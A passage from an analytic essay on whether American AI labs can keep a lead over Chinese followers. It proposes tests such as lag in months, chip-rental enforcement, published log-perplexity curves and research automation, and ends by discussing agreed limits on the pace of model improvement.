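A growing performance gap would not settle the argument, because in the Nelson-Phelps model the gap grows whenever the frontier speeds up, even if followers copy as fast as ever. The lag in months is a better test, because a faster frontier should shorten it if the copying rate, c, stays constant. If several evaluators find that China's lag has passed 12 months while American progress is still speeding up, then either leaks have slowed sharply or the leader's own models are doing something followers cannot copy. People who expect convergence would have to reconsider.

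They should also reconsider their view if a company's rate of progress doubles a second time while its compute grows at the old rate and no new training method explains it. According to nostalgebraist, each company has already had its one gain from reinforcement learning, so a second doubling would be hard to explain without AI-led research. Another warning sign would be if Chinese laboratories failed for a year or more to repeat OpenAI's jump in pretraining.

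Some results would also count against the view that a lead can last. If Washington enforces its new rule on renting chips abroad, the defences against distillation hold, and Chinese models are still four to nine months behind at the end of 2027, then the leaks were not what kept China close. If OpenAI's log-perplexity goes back to falling at its old rate, that would favour the explanation of a one-time backlog. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's figures that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027. If that happens and Epoch AI's index rises no faster than it does now, then automating research tasks is much less powerful than Cotra's arithmetic implies.

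Outsiders may not be able to run these tests, because the most informative data are on unreleased models and companies have reasons to withhold them. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that publishing the record shows competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands. Anthropic followed with its own curve on December 4. But the companies' curves are hard to compare because they use different data and split text into tokens differently. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, which may account for much of the recent progress.

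Both men published their records to support agreed limits on how fast models improve, so that the ability to understand and monitor AI can keep up. If American companies adopt such limits and Chinese companies do not, the American companies could lose their lead by choosing to slow down. In the model, a lower g brings the follower closer in capability but the follower never passes the leader, though a real follower that does its own research could.
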